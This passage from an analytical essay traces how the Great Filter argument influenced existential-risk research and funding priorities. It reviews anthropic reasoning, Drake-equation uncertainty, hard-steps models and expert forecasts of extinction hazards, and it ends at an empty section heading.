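Effective altruists compared causes using a method that Beard and Torres trace to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They judged how important a problem was, how neglected it was, and how much progress extra work would make, which they called tractability. A researcher who became convinced of a future filter would have reason to rate extinction as a more important problem, but would still need to know which hazard to work on and whether the work would help.

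Many longtermists used this method to choose the problem of making a superintelligent machine share human values. They chose it because it seemed tractable and received much less attention than nuclear weapons or climate change. Beard and Torres write that these longtermists didn't necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. Engineered and natural pandemics became another priority because effective altruists judged that they needed more resources, and neither choice required an opinion about extraterrestrials.

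The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford began work in 2018 under Hilary Greaves. Its researchers used philosophy and economics to study how people should try to influence the distant future when they know little about the effects of their actions. This agenda was broad enough to include anthropic arguments and work on the filter. But the central question was how to choose among causes, and knowing the chance of extinction would not settle that question.

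Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk took a more practical approach. In a 2018 paper, Shahar Avin and his colleagues broke a global catastrophe into three parts:

- Some critical system, such as the food supply, fails.
- The damage spreads around the world, perhaps through the air, through trade networks or through something that copies itself, such as a virus.
- People fail to prevent the damage or limit it.

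Ash from a volcanic eruption might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests on every continent, and governments might have no plan for feeding people. The scheme helps researchers find places to intervene, such as food reserves, even if they can't stop the eruption. To use it, they need to know how a disaster would unfold, which they can't learn from the absence of alien signals.

Other disagreements in the third wave were also about conditions on Earth. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that researchers preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one academic discipline. She wanted more work on slow problems such as soil erosion, shortages of fresh water and overpopulation. She thought researchers should care about harm to living people, whether or not a disaster also prevented an enormous future population from existing.

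Kuhlemann's paper appeared in the journal *Foresight* in 2019, as did a paper by Hanson, Olle Häggström and others on the long-term paths civilization might take. In a blog post titled *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, Häggström (2019) announced ten papers from a research programme that he and Anders Sandberg had organized in Gothenburg in 2017. He labelled the post "the great filter", so a search for that label would lead to the entire programme, including work like Kuhlemann's on problems that have little to do with astronomy.

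### Money and staff

Beard and Torres write that effective altruism's most significant contribution to existential-risk research was perhaps the money and people it brought to the field. The movement's supporters helped existing organizations, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They also helped found new ones. Beard and Torres date the Cambridge centre to 2012, the Future of Life Institute to 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2016 and the Global Priorities Institute to 2018.

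AI attracted a growing share of this attention after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. A few months earlier, he had told Andersen that civilizations dying out on their only planet might explain the silence. But he had used the silence to argue for settling Mars, and he had direct worries about powerful machines, so the remark is weak evidence that the Great Filter argument motivated his donation.

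The Future of Humanity Institute also benefited from the growth in funding when Open Philanthropy committed about £13 million to it in 2018. But the institute, where Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Hanson had discussed the filter as colleagues, closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Funders' interest in existential risk had grown during the same years. The closure should therefore not be read as a judgment on the Great Filter argument. It may still have made work on the filter harder, since few other employers would pay a philosopher to spend months on the subject.

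By 2025, the large organizations were concentrating even more on AI. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced that year that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It used the term to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and continued to fund work on advanced AI and pandemic preparedness. The likely speed of AI progress and the shortage of people working on its risks are enough to explain these choices.

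### Priorities that only the filter would support

A fairer test of the Great Filter argument's influence is to look for priorities that people would have had much less reason to adopt without it. Concern about AI or pandemics is weak evidence of that influence, because so many other arguments support the same concern.

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested in the forum's entry on the great filter that the argument increases the value of astrobiology and of projects like SETI, since these could show how much of the filter lies ahead. Hanson had recommended the same kind of research in 1998.

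Another suggestion, in the edit history of the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the LessWrong entry, is that if the filter lies ahead, people should favour ways of reducing risk that other civilizations would rarely have tried, since foresight alone has presumably failed to save them.

The earlier example of ten billion civilizations shows how this would work. If one in ten tried some strategy, such as a treaty against dangerous technology, there would have been a billion attempts and no visible success. The chance of success would then have to be below about three in a billion, because at any higher rate there would be at least a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If only one civilization in ten billion ever tried a strategy, there would have been about one attempt, and its failure would say very little about the chances of another. (A civilization that survived quietly would count as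 a failure here, so the calculation concerns visible expansion and may be too pessimistic about survival.)

These recommendations are distinctive enough that it would be noticeable if funders had followed them. Beard and Torres write that effective altruists came to support work on global poverty, farmed animals, mental illness and the far future, with AI and biological risks as priorities within the last. They don't list astrobiology or SETI, or describe anyone choosing a strategy because aliens were unlikely to have thought of it. They could easily have missed a small grant, but a major programme would have been hard to overlook.

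The advice about uncommon strategies is also hard to follow, because nobody knows what other civilizations would try, and a strategy may be rare because it is a bad one. Governments should still monitor diseases and inspect laboratories even if every civilization would think of doing so, because these measures work against ordinary hazards.

### Mentions, motives and the size of the decline

People's published reasons don't always reflect their motives. A student might read about the filter, become worried about extinction, and later give other reasons for working on AI. Researchers who thought the argument too strange for a grant application might have left it out. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that people held back criticism of effective altruism because they feared losing funding, and the same fear could have affected which arguments they published. The filter may therefore have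 led more people into existential-risk research than the documents show.

Mentions can also overstate the argument's influence. The web pages Hanson counted show that the phrase spread, but someone who uses it to describe a film or a Martian fossil may not have changed any estimate because of the argument. Showing that the argument changed priorities would require something like a grant decision that cites it, or a researcher saying they changed subject because of it.

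The evidence for a decline is weaker than it may appear, partly because the argument had little influence to begin with. Bostrom gave the filter a modest role in 2002 and did not use it to justify his recommendations, so the argument did not direct the field early on and then lose that position. The documents better fit a history in which the argument was a respected piece of indirect evidence in a very small field, which then grew mainly in other directions.

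A field can grow in this way without losing interest in the argument. Suppose researchers once wrote 20 papers a year on existential risk, including two about the filter, and later wrote 500, including five about the filter. Work on the filter would have more than doubled while its share fell from 10 percent to 1 percent. Work on the filter did continue after AI safety grew. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues proposed astronomical tests of it in 2020, Hanson returned to it in 2021, and biologists and computer scientists were still using his list of steps in 2026. The decline is therefore better described as a falling share of a larger field.

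## Challenges to the inference from silence to danger

That share may have fallen because researchers found faults in the argument itself. The silence of the sky is a warning only if there was good reason to expect other civilizations, and in 2018 three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute argued that there was not. Other writers have debated what we can infer from our own existence, how fast civilizations spread, and whether the past steps were hard. Some of this work makes a future filter look less likely, and some makes it look much more likely.

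### How an average can hide an empty galaxy

People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for L years.

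Estimates of how many civilizations exist usually multiply together a best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, objected that this treats every guess as certain. In their example, there are nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance of a civilization at any one star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding it empty would be about 4 × 10^-44. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the whole product tiny.

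The average number of civilizations can be large even when the galaxy is probably empty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the galaxy has ten million civilizations and a 90 percent chance that it has none. The average is then one million.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in two ways. They first collected published guesses for each factor and recombined them at random. They then chose their own ranges, of which the range for the origin of life was by far the widest. Nobody knows how quickly life starts in suitable material, how much of that material a young planet has, or how long the material lasts. They judged that the combined uncertainty spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. They centred the range on one origin of life per habitable planet, which favours a crowded galaxy.

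| | Published guesses recombined | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilizations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

These are the chances before accounting for the silence, which raised the figures in the last column to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. Failed radio searches changed the figures by only a few points. The high figures come from the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

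### Why an expected silence is less frightening

Let F be the probability, before looking at the sky, of a future filter strong enough to stop every civilization at our level. Let r be the probability that the past steps are so hard that the sky would be empty anyway. If the two are independent, the probability of a future filter after finding the sky empty is

F / (F + (1 − F) × r)

The silence can therefore never multiply F by more than 1/r. With F at 5 percent, the result depends heavily on r:

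| Chance that the past steps alone would leave the sky empty | Chance of a future filter after the silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5.5% |

The top row describes someone who was sure that the universe should be full of civilizations, and that person has good reason to be alarmed. If r is 38 percent, the second probability that Sandberg and colleagues calculated from their own ranges, the probability of a future filter rises from 5 to about 12 percent, which is notable but not enough to make a minor concern the main one.

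Sandberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking which estimates in the Drake equation the silence should change. Depending on the kind of evidence, the silence lowered their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowered their median estimate of how long civilizations last by at most a factor of about two. They concluded that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

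This result depends partly on the ranges they chose. They let the probability of life arising vary enormously, but assumed that between 1 and 100 percent of intelligent species become detectable. That leaves almost no room for a future filter that stops all but one civilization in ten billion. They acknowledged that the result could change if that percentage were radically uncertain, or if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. They defend their range by arguing that a future filter would have to be extraordinarily reliable, and that claims about what every alien society must do are speculative. These are good reasons to think such a filter unlikely, but not to exclude it almost entirely from the calculation.

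Sandberg and colleagues also treated the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström had shown that strong correlations between the factors can change the filter argument, for example if life spreads between neighbouring planets. Sandberg and colleagues tested this case, as well as gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions, and found only a modest effect.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay posted online, criticizes what they left out. It accepts that a large early filter is plausible given current science, but argues that people who treat their own existence as evidence have an overwhelming reason to reject such a filter. This would make r almost zero in the formula above.

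### What our own existence might imply

The criticism relies on the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used this rule to argue that the filter is probably ahead of us. She imagined three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches humanity's stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three reach it in the third. We might therefore be on any of five planets, three of which are in the world with the filter ahead. If all three worlds seemed equally likely at first, the probability of a future filter rises from one third to three fifths.

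For a more realistic example, suppose that a past filter would leave one civilization at our level in the observable universe, while a future filter would allow ten billion to reach it and then stop them all. Someone who initially gives the future filter a 1 percent chance, and then applies the self-indication assumption, must multiply the odds of a future filter by ten billion. The chance that the filter is in the past then falls from 99 percent to about one in a hundred million.

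Hanson accepted the argument. He had adopted self-indication partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, but it now gave him another reason to expect doom. In his blog post *Very Bad News*, he wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was "far more eager to improve our refuges". Documents from this field rarely include such an explicit statement that a filter argument changed what a researcher wanted people to do. But Hanson had recommended refuges since 1998, so the argument strengthened an existing priority.

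Hanson returned to the subject later that year in *Beware Future Filters*. If even 10 percent of the filter, measured in factors of ten, is still ahead, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of starting a visible wave of colonization. For a filter of 10^22, 10 percent is 2.2 factors of ten, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 160. He added that humanity might also fail to expand by choosing to stop all colonists.

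### Objections to Grace's argument

*SIA won't doom you*, a LessWrong reply by someone who had at first accepted the argument, makes two objections, one of which is about time. A civilization that appeared two thousand years after its galaxy formed and saw nobody else would have no reason to suspect a filter, because it might be the first. One that appeared a trillion years later and saw nobody would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. Since we know roughly how old our galaxy is, the self-indication assumption should favour worlds with many civilizations at our level now. To infer danger, we must also assume that many civilizations were at our level long ago and failed to expand.

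Grace replied in the comments that this assumption is reasonable because a filter that worked in the past has probably not moved. Her critic described a galaxy in which life everywhere takes several billion years to start and then meets no filter. Self-indication favours that galaxy too, although it contains no danger. Another commenter thought it implausible that civilizations would go from rare to common just before our time.

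The other objection is about which worlds to compare. *SIA won't doom you* considers two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one, and gives each a 25 percent chance. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our level as the other. Applying the rule raises the probability of each more populous world to a third and lowers that of each less populous world to a sixth, so the chance of a late filter stays at one half. Grace answered that this works only because the more populous early-filter world has more planets. Comparing worlds of the same size restores the shift towards a late filter. I expect no one thinks early filters come with bigger universes, so her reply seems right, though the objector still expected only a minor increase in the danger.

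A different objection is that we know too much about our planet to reason as if we could be any civilization at our stage. Only one place in the observable universe matches our memories of Earth, however many other civilizations there are, so their number might seem irrelevant. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* made this objection and then withdrew it. Even given our detailed knowledge of Earth, the planet is more likely to be inhabited if the filter comes late. If an early filter allows life on one planet in four, Earth has a one in four chance of having anyone on it to hold those memories. If the filter comes late and all four planets have life, Earth is certain to be inhabited.

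Simulations raise another problem for the argument. If advanced civilizations run many simulations of people like us, self-indication favours worlds that contain those simulations, which can exist only if at least one civilization survived long enough to build them. A commenter on the same post reports that Carl Shulman and Bostrom made this point in a paper that took no position on self-indication itself.

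### A conclusion that depends on a contested rule

Rejecting self-indication doesn't necessarily remove the danger. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied two rival rules as well as self-indication. The self-sampling assumption favours worlds in which a larger fraction of observers are like oneself. Full non-indexical conditioning favours worlds in which it is more likely that someone would have exactly the evidence one has, including everything one knows and remembers. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she reported that all three rules basically agree that future filters are larger than people otherwise think. She is more guarded in her abstract, where she notes that at most one of the rules is correct and that self-sampling gives different results under some assumptions.

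Philosophers still disagree about which rule to use. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

The disagreement makes Grace's result hard to use in planning. In the earlier example, the chance of a future filter is 1 percent for someone who ignores their own existence and almost 100 percent for someone who applies self-indication. Someone who gives self-indication a 10 percent chance of being right, and weights the two answers accordingly, gets about 11 percent. Almost all of that figure comes from their confidence in a philosophical principle, so a new telescope or a better study of nuclear war would hardly change it. A philosophical argument that raised their confidence to 20 percent would nearly double it.

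### Civilizations that are fast and far away

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humanity appeared so early. If life must pass n hard steps, the chance that it has passed them all by time t grows as t^n, so most civilizations should arise much later, around small stars that last far longer than the sun. The paper's explanation is that expanding civilizations will eventually fill the universe, so any civilization that finds it empty must arise before then. We see no expanding civilizations because they are far away and spread at more than half the speed of light, so their light arrives only a little before they do. If we were in a position to see them, they would probably be here already. On this model, they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants might meet them in 200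 million to 2 billion years.

The model implies a smaller filter but doesn't show where it lies. Each expanding civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, with an average of about 100 million stars each, so one civilization succeeds for every 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars, instead of none among 10^22. Hanson and colleagues allowed for obstacles between humanity's stage and expansion, but had no estimate of how many civilizations fail there. They calculated that if even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy, we should expect fewer than about one in ten thousand to expand. They wrote that such low odds "would bode badly for humanity's future". In a post that July, Hanson still called the size of the future filter a key question.

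*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026) questions whether expansion would be visible at all, since machines might spread through space without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. Failing to see an expanding frontier would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Looking for alien artifacts, for instance in images of the Moon, would make more sense. The silence would also be less alarming, but only if nearly every expanding civilization stayed quiet, because a single conspicuous one should be visible.

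### Doubts about the hard steps

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that evolution had some hard steps. Mills and colleagues, who posted their reassessment in 2024 and published it in 2025, cite objections to parts of the hard-steps model from as early as 1984. They propose an alternative with no hard steps.

Carter had noticed that humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable lifetime, now estimated at about 5.6 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed. He could see no reason for the delay if evolution's steps were easy. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because the atmosphere took so long to accumulate enough oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about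 the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of the planet's history.

They also doubt that a step which seems to have happened only once must be improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the much older event that gave plants theirs. Scientists know of only three such species, and if these had lived and vanished more than half a billion years ago, nobody would recognize them as a second case. The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. For example, living things filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

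Mills and colleagues present these doubts as arguments against the model the Great Filter depends on. But if the past steps were easier, the danger ahead looks greater. In the formula above, lowering r from 50 to 10 percent raises the chance of a future filter from 9.5 to 34 percent. Their argument is reassuring only to people who also doubt that the universe is empty, as many SETI researchers do.

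The filter could still lie in the past even without hard biological steps. The Earth's mass, composition or orbit may be unusual, or few planets may ever build up enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues accept that both are possible and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They propose testing it by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like exoplanets. If life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis arise easily, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older ones. For anyone who accepts Hanson's premises, that finding would be a warning that the filter may lie ahead.

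### Did these challenges cause the decline?

The 2018 paper came too late to explain why existential-risk researchers turned to AI. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* four years earlier, and Musk's donation for AI safety research followed in January 2015. Sandberg and colleagues do credit Max Tegmark's 2014 book with a similar argument. Tegmark thought the distance to the nearest civilization could be of almost any order of magnitude. Only six orders of magnitude lie between the size of our galaxy and the size of the observable universe, so if nobody else is in the galaxy, the nearest neighbours are probably too far away to see. Researchers in Oxford may also have discussed the 2018 argument before publishing it, but Bostrom had already expressed doubts in 2002 about how much we could learn from the filter.

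Grace's 2010 argument came before the growth of AI safety, but it made a future filter seem more likely. If technical results had set the field's priorities, interest in the filter should have begun to surge that year. The expansion model and the reassessment of the hard steps came later, and the reassessment gives people who accept Hanson's premises more reason to worry.

The 2018 paper may still have discouraged people from returning to the argument. Ord, who co-wrote it, estimated the risks in *The Precipice* two years later without relying on the filter. This sequence suggests that the paper had an influence, but he could have left the filter out because he was estimating each hazard from its own causes.

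## Why the argument could not rank hazards

Ord's method points to a weakness in the Great Filter argument: even if biologists and astronomers proved that the filter lies ahead, a foundation with $100 million to spend on preventing extinction still wouldn't know which hazard to spend it on, when to expect that hazard, or what might stop it.

The argument does not fix the date of a future filter, because the filter only has to stop a civilization before it becomes visible from far away, and Hanson allowed up to a million years for that. A disaster in 2040 and one in the year 40,000 would fit the absence of visible civilizations equally well.

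The silence doesn't help identify the hazard either. An empty sky is about equally likely under every universal hazard, meaning one that stops nearly all civilizations at our stage, so by Bayes' rule, seeing an empty sky raises the probability of each by about the same factor. Suppose someone gives engineered disease a 0.4 percent chance of being a universal hazard and some physics accident a 0.1 percent chance. If they also think the past steps had a 10 percent chance of emptying the sky on their own, the silence raises the two figures to about 3.8 and 1 percent. Engineered disease is still four times as likely as the accident, and that ratio came from what the person already knew about disease and physics.

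So people who start from the same observation, that we see no sign of alien civilizations, can give opposite advice. In 1998 Hanson thought that the silence might call for humanity to be "much more wary of possible disasters", and he was willing to give up some economic growth to protect ecosystems. The economist Wim Naudé of RWTH Aachen University wants to keep the economy growing until humanity can expand into the galaxy, and to speed up the development of AI as a precaution. One of his arguments uses the "dark forest" hypothesis, which holds that civilizations hide because others might destroy them. Hanson and Naudé disagree about which dangers matter most, and astronomical observations cannot settle that disagreement.

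### Size, neglectedness and tractability

The three criteria that effective altruists use to compare problems show what is missing. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, has written them as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are the problem's size, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a large increase for a field that spends ten million, but almost nothing for one that spends ten billion.

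Spending on a larger hazard can easily do less good per dollar. Suppose one hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction this century, and the world spends $100 million on preventing it. A second has a 2 percent chance, and the world spends $10 billion. If doubling the spending would remove a tenth of the risk in each case, an extra $100 million would reduce the risk from the smaller hazard by 0.1 percentage points and the risk from the larger one by about 0.002 points, a fiftieth as much.

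Someone convinced that the filter lies in the future knows at most that the combined danger is enormous. They don't know how much each hazard contributes to it, and they can't look up spending on a hazard nobody has named.

Their conviction also makes the problem look less tractable. In the earlier example, in which ten billion civilizations reached our level and none expanded, humanity's chance is about one in ten billion. A programme that doubled this chance would add one in ten billion. If the filter is in the past and humanity faces an ordinary 20 percent risk, a programme that removed just a hundredth of that risk would add 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 million times as much. Even someone 90 percent sure that the filter lies ahead would do about two million times more good with the second programme. (This counts only visible expansion as success. A programme that gave people another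 thousand good years before the end would be worth something too.)

### Alexander's list of suspects

One way to identify a specific hazard from the argument is to ask which familiar hazard could be the filter. Alexander (2014) tried this in *Don't fear the Filter*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, and rejected all of them, mainly because the filter must stop almost every civilization. Global warming might kill 100 million civilizations out of every billion, or even 900 million, but he could not believe that it kills 999,999,999. Some civilization would cut its emissions in time, and we would see its descendants.

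His rejection of warming as a Great Filter holds. Planets differ in fuel supply and climate sensitivity, and species differ in how well they cooperate. It would be a very strange coincidence if all these differences left the outcome unchanged.

Nuclear war is a slightly harder case, because its risk builds up over time. If civilizations each have a 1 percent chance per year of a war that ends them for good, about 13 percent survive two centuries, but only one in ten billion survives 2,300 years. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on civilizations either spreading into space within a few centuries or, in at least a few cases, making a lasting peace. Both seem likely enough among billions of species, so his rejection of nuclear war as the Filter probably holds as well.

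He also considered transcendence, in which advanced civilizations withdraw into a higher or virtual existence and lose interest in the stars. He found it hard to believe that nearly all of them would do so. His objection depends on Hanson's earlier point that a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion, and it is only as strong as that premise. Transcendence would not necessarily be a catastrophe, so even a convincing case for it would not identify a hazard for a funder to prevent.

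Alexander's rejection of alien exterminators is weaker. He reasoned that a civilization powerful enough to destroy all its rivals would have noticed life on Earth long before anyone here built a radio, and would have acted by now. But this assumes that the exterminators object to life in general. They might wait until a species becomes dangerous, for reasons nobody here can guess. If they exist, there is probably little that humanity could do about them, so this suspect is no more useful to a funder than transcendence. (He rejected hostile AI too, which raises separate problems.)

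A hazard that has been ruled out as the Great Filter can still be dangerous. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reported Bostrom's warning that humanity could still face great dangers even if the filter is behind it. Nuclear war and climate change both fail Alexander's test, yet one could be a hundred times more likely than the other to end civilization. Finding out whether it is requires studying weapons and the climate.

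### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued that even if a funder managed to pick a hazard and a plan for avoiding it, the choice itself should make the funder doubt the plan. *Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman 2012), a post on his own blog and on Overcoming Bias, compared humanity's position to a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was always in Aleppo.

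Written out, the objection has four steps:

1. Most of the filter lies ahead, so almost every civilization like ours fails to reach the stars.
2. Civilizations therefore almost never adopt a strategy that works.
3. Humanity is probably fairly typical, so a strategy that humanity adopts is probably one that many others adopted.
4. Humanity's adopting a strategy is therefore strong evidence that the strategy fails.

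The third step is the surprising one, and an example with invented numbers shows how large its effect can be. Suppose that the filter has stopped all of ten billion civilizations at our level. Judged on its merits, some strategy has a 90 percent chance of being one that works. It is equally likely that one civilization in ten adopts it or that only one in a trillion does. The silence means that the strategy can't be both common and effective, which lowers the chance that it works from 90 to about 82 percent.

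Humanity then adopts the strategy. This is a hundred billion times more probable if the strategy is common than if it is rare, so the strategy is almost certainly common. About a billion civilizations have therefore already tried it, and all of them failed. The chance that it works is now about one in eleven billion.

Shulman applied this to awareness of the Great Filter itself, which he thought too common among civilizations to be what saves any of them.

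His objection implies that a warning based on astronomical evidence wouldn't improve anyone's chances much. It doesn't mean that humanity should give up precautions, because adopting a strategy doesn't cause it to fail. Doing nothing is also a strategy, probably the most common one, and on Shulman's assumptions it has the worst record.

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Great Filter isn’t magic either*, gave a partial answer. He asked whether people who take the filter seriously run the world now, or ever will. If that is very unlikely here, it is presumably unlikely elsewhere, so few civilizations would have acted on the argument. The best outcome, he argued, would be that powerful people take the filter seriously and that evidence shows persuading them was hard. He acknowledged that success would itself suggest that persuasion is easy, but thought that achieving something that looks very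 difficult is still some evidence that it is difficult.

Armstrong's answer helps only if nearly all civilizations ignored the argument. If one in a million of the ten billion civilizations acted on it, then ten thousand did, and all of them failed.

### Looking for strategies nobody else tried

Shulman made an exception for strategies that became possible only through "some bizarre fluke". He thought such a strategy might improve humanity's chances, though humanity would still almost certainly fail. This gives unusual strategies some priority over obvious ones. The economist James Miller and a co-author developed the point in 2017, arguing that the silence should lower our confidence in strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and seem likely to succeed, because earlier civilizations are most likely to have tried those.

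In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, the futurist Alexey Turchin and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn this into a procedure by proposing that humanity choose part of its future at random. A man who tosses a coin to decide between Damascus and Aleppo has an even chance of avoiding Death, who can predict his reasoning but not the coin toss. Humanity might likewise use a random number generator to decide whether to give up nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics, or whether to develop quickly or slowly.

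The number of civilizations that have already failed limits how well the random strategy can work. If a hundred have failed, the strategy can't save more than about one in a hundred, because otherwise we would probably see a survivor. Humanity would make about seven random yes-or-no choices, which give 128 combinations, and would have at best a 1 percent chance of surviving. If ten billion have failed, humanity would need about 33 choices and would have about a one in ten billion chance.

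Vladimir Slepnev, commenting on a draft, suggested that there was a better method than pure chance. He imagined a student who has to guess which fruit an examiner is thinking of, and who knows that an equally clever student has just failed. The earlier student probably said "apple", so this one should guess something else. If many students have already failed, a new one should skip the most obvious answers and pick the next one down. Turchin and Yampolskiy replied that civilizations don't know how many came before them. If they all guess a hundred, they will all skip the same hundred answers and choose the same one next.

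The procedure fails as practical advice because it can do harm if the filter is in the past. Suppose someone gives a future filter a 10 percent chance and thinks that a hundred civilizations have failed. Acting at random then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. If acting at random also raises the risk by more than about 0.11 points in the other 90 percent of cases, it does more harm than good. Abandoning synthetic biology at random could easily do that, since people might need it to make vaccines. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that random choices make sense only for someone confident of a future filter. They also admit that the world would first have to agree to act on the output of the random number generator, and they call the method a last resort.

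Miller and his co-author had two suggestions that cost much less. Astronomers could look for knowledge that was unavailable earlier in the universe's history, since no earlier civilization could have used it. They could also search for planets that physics experiments had destroyed. The second search might supply evidence that the filter argument lacks, because the wreckage could show what destroyed a civilization. Until somebody finds such wreckage, a funder has to learn about hazards on Earth.

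### Estimating hazards one at a time

Direct hazard analysis means estimating a risk from its own causes, mechanisms and history. Asteroids are the clearest case. Astronomers count the objects whose orbits cross the Earth's, estimate how many they have missed, and calculate when any known object could hit. A funder can see from this how large the remaining danger is and how much another telescope would reduce it.

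Few other hazards allow such precise work, but researchers can still assess each one separately. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a forecasting tournament in 2022 and reported the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular hazards, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting short-term events. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table compares the median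 forecasts of extinction by 2100 with Ord's figures, which also include disasters that some people survive.

| Hazard | Ord, 2020 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
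| Unforeseen hazards from human activity | 1 in 30 | – | – |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 6% | 1% |

These estimates differ widely. The experts thought extinction from an engineered disease was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to bring the groups closer. But AI ranks first in all three columns, and the other hazards can be ranked within each. Nobody can derive such a ranking from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. People can also investigate the specific questions behind the disagreements, such as whether a disease could reach every isolated community.

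In 2025 the institute published a narrower study of AI and biological risk that came closer to what a funder needs, because its estimates included a date, a cause and the value of a remedy. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 percent if, despite that ability, AI companies added strong safeguards and governments required checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because an epidemic of that size is far from extinction.

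New Space Economy (2026) repeated several of Ord's risk estimates in January and described the hazards as the risks that "define the Great Filter". Ord's estimates are too low for that. A total risk of one in six would leave five out of six civilizations alive after a century. That is a reduction of less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, and the whole filter needs 22 orders of magnitude. If Ord's estimates are right, this century's hazards are serious, but most of the filter lies elsewhere.

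### What the silence can still add

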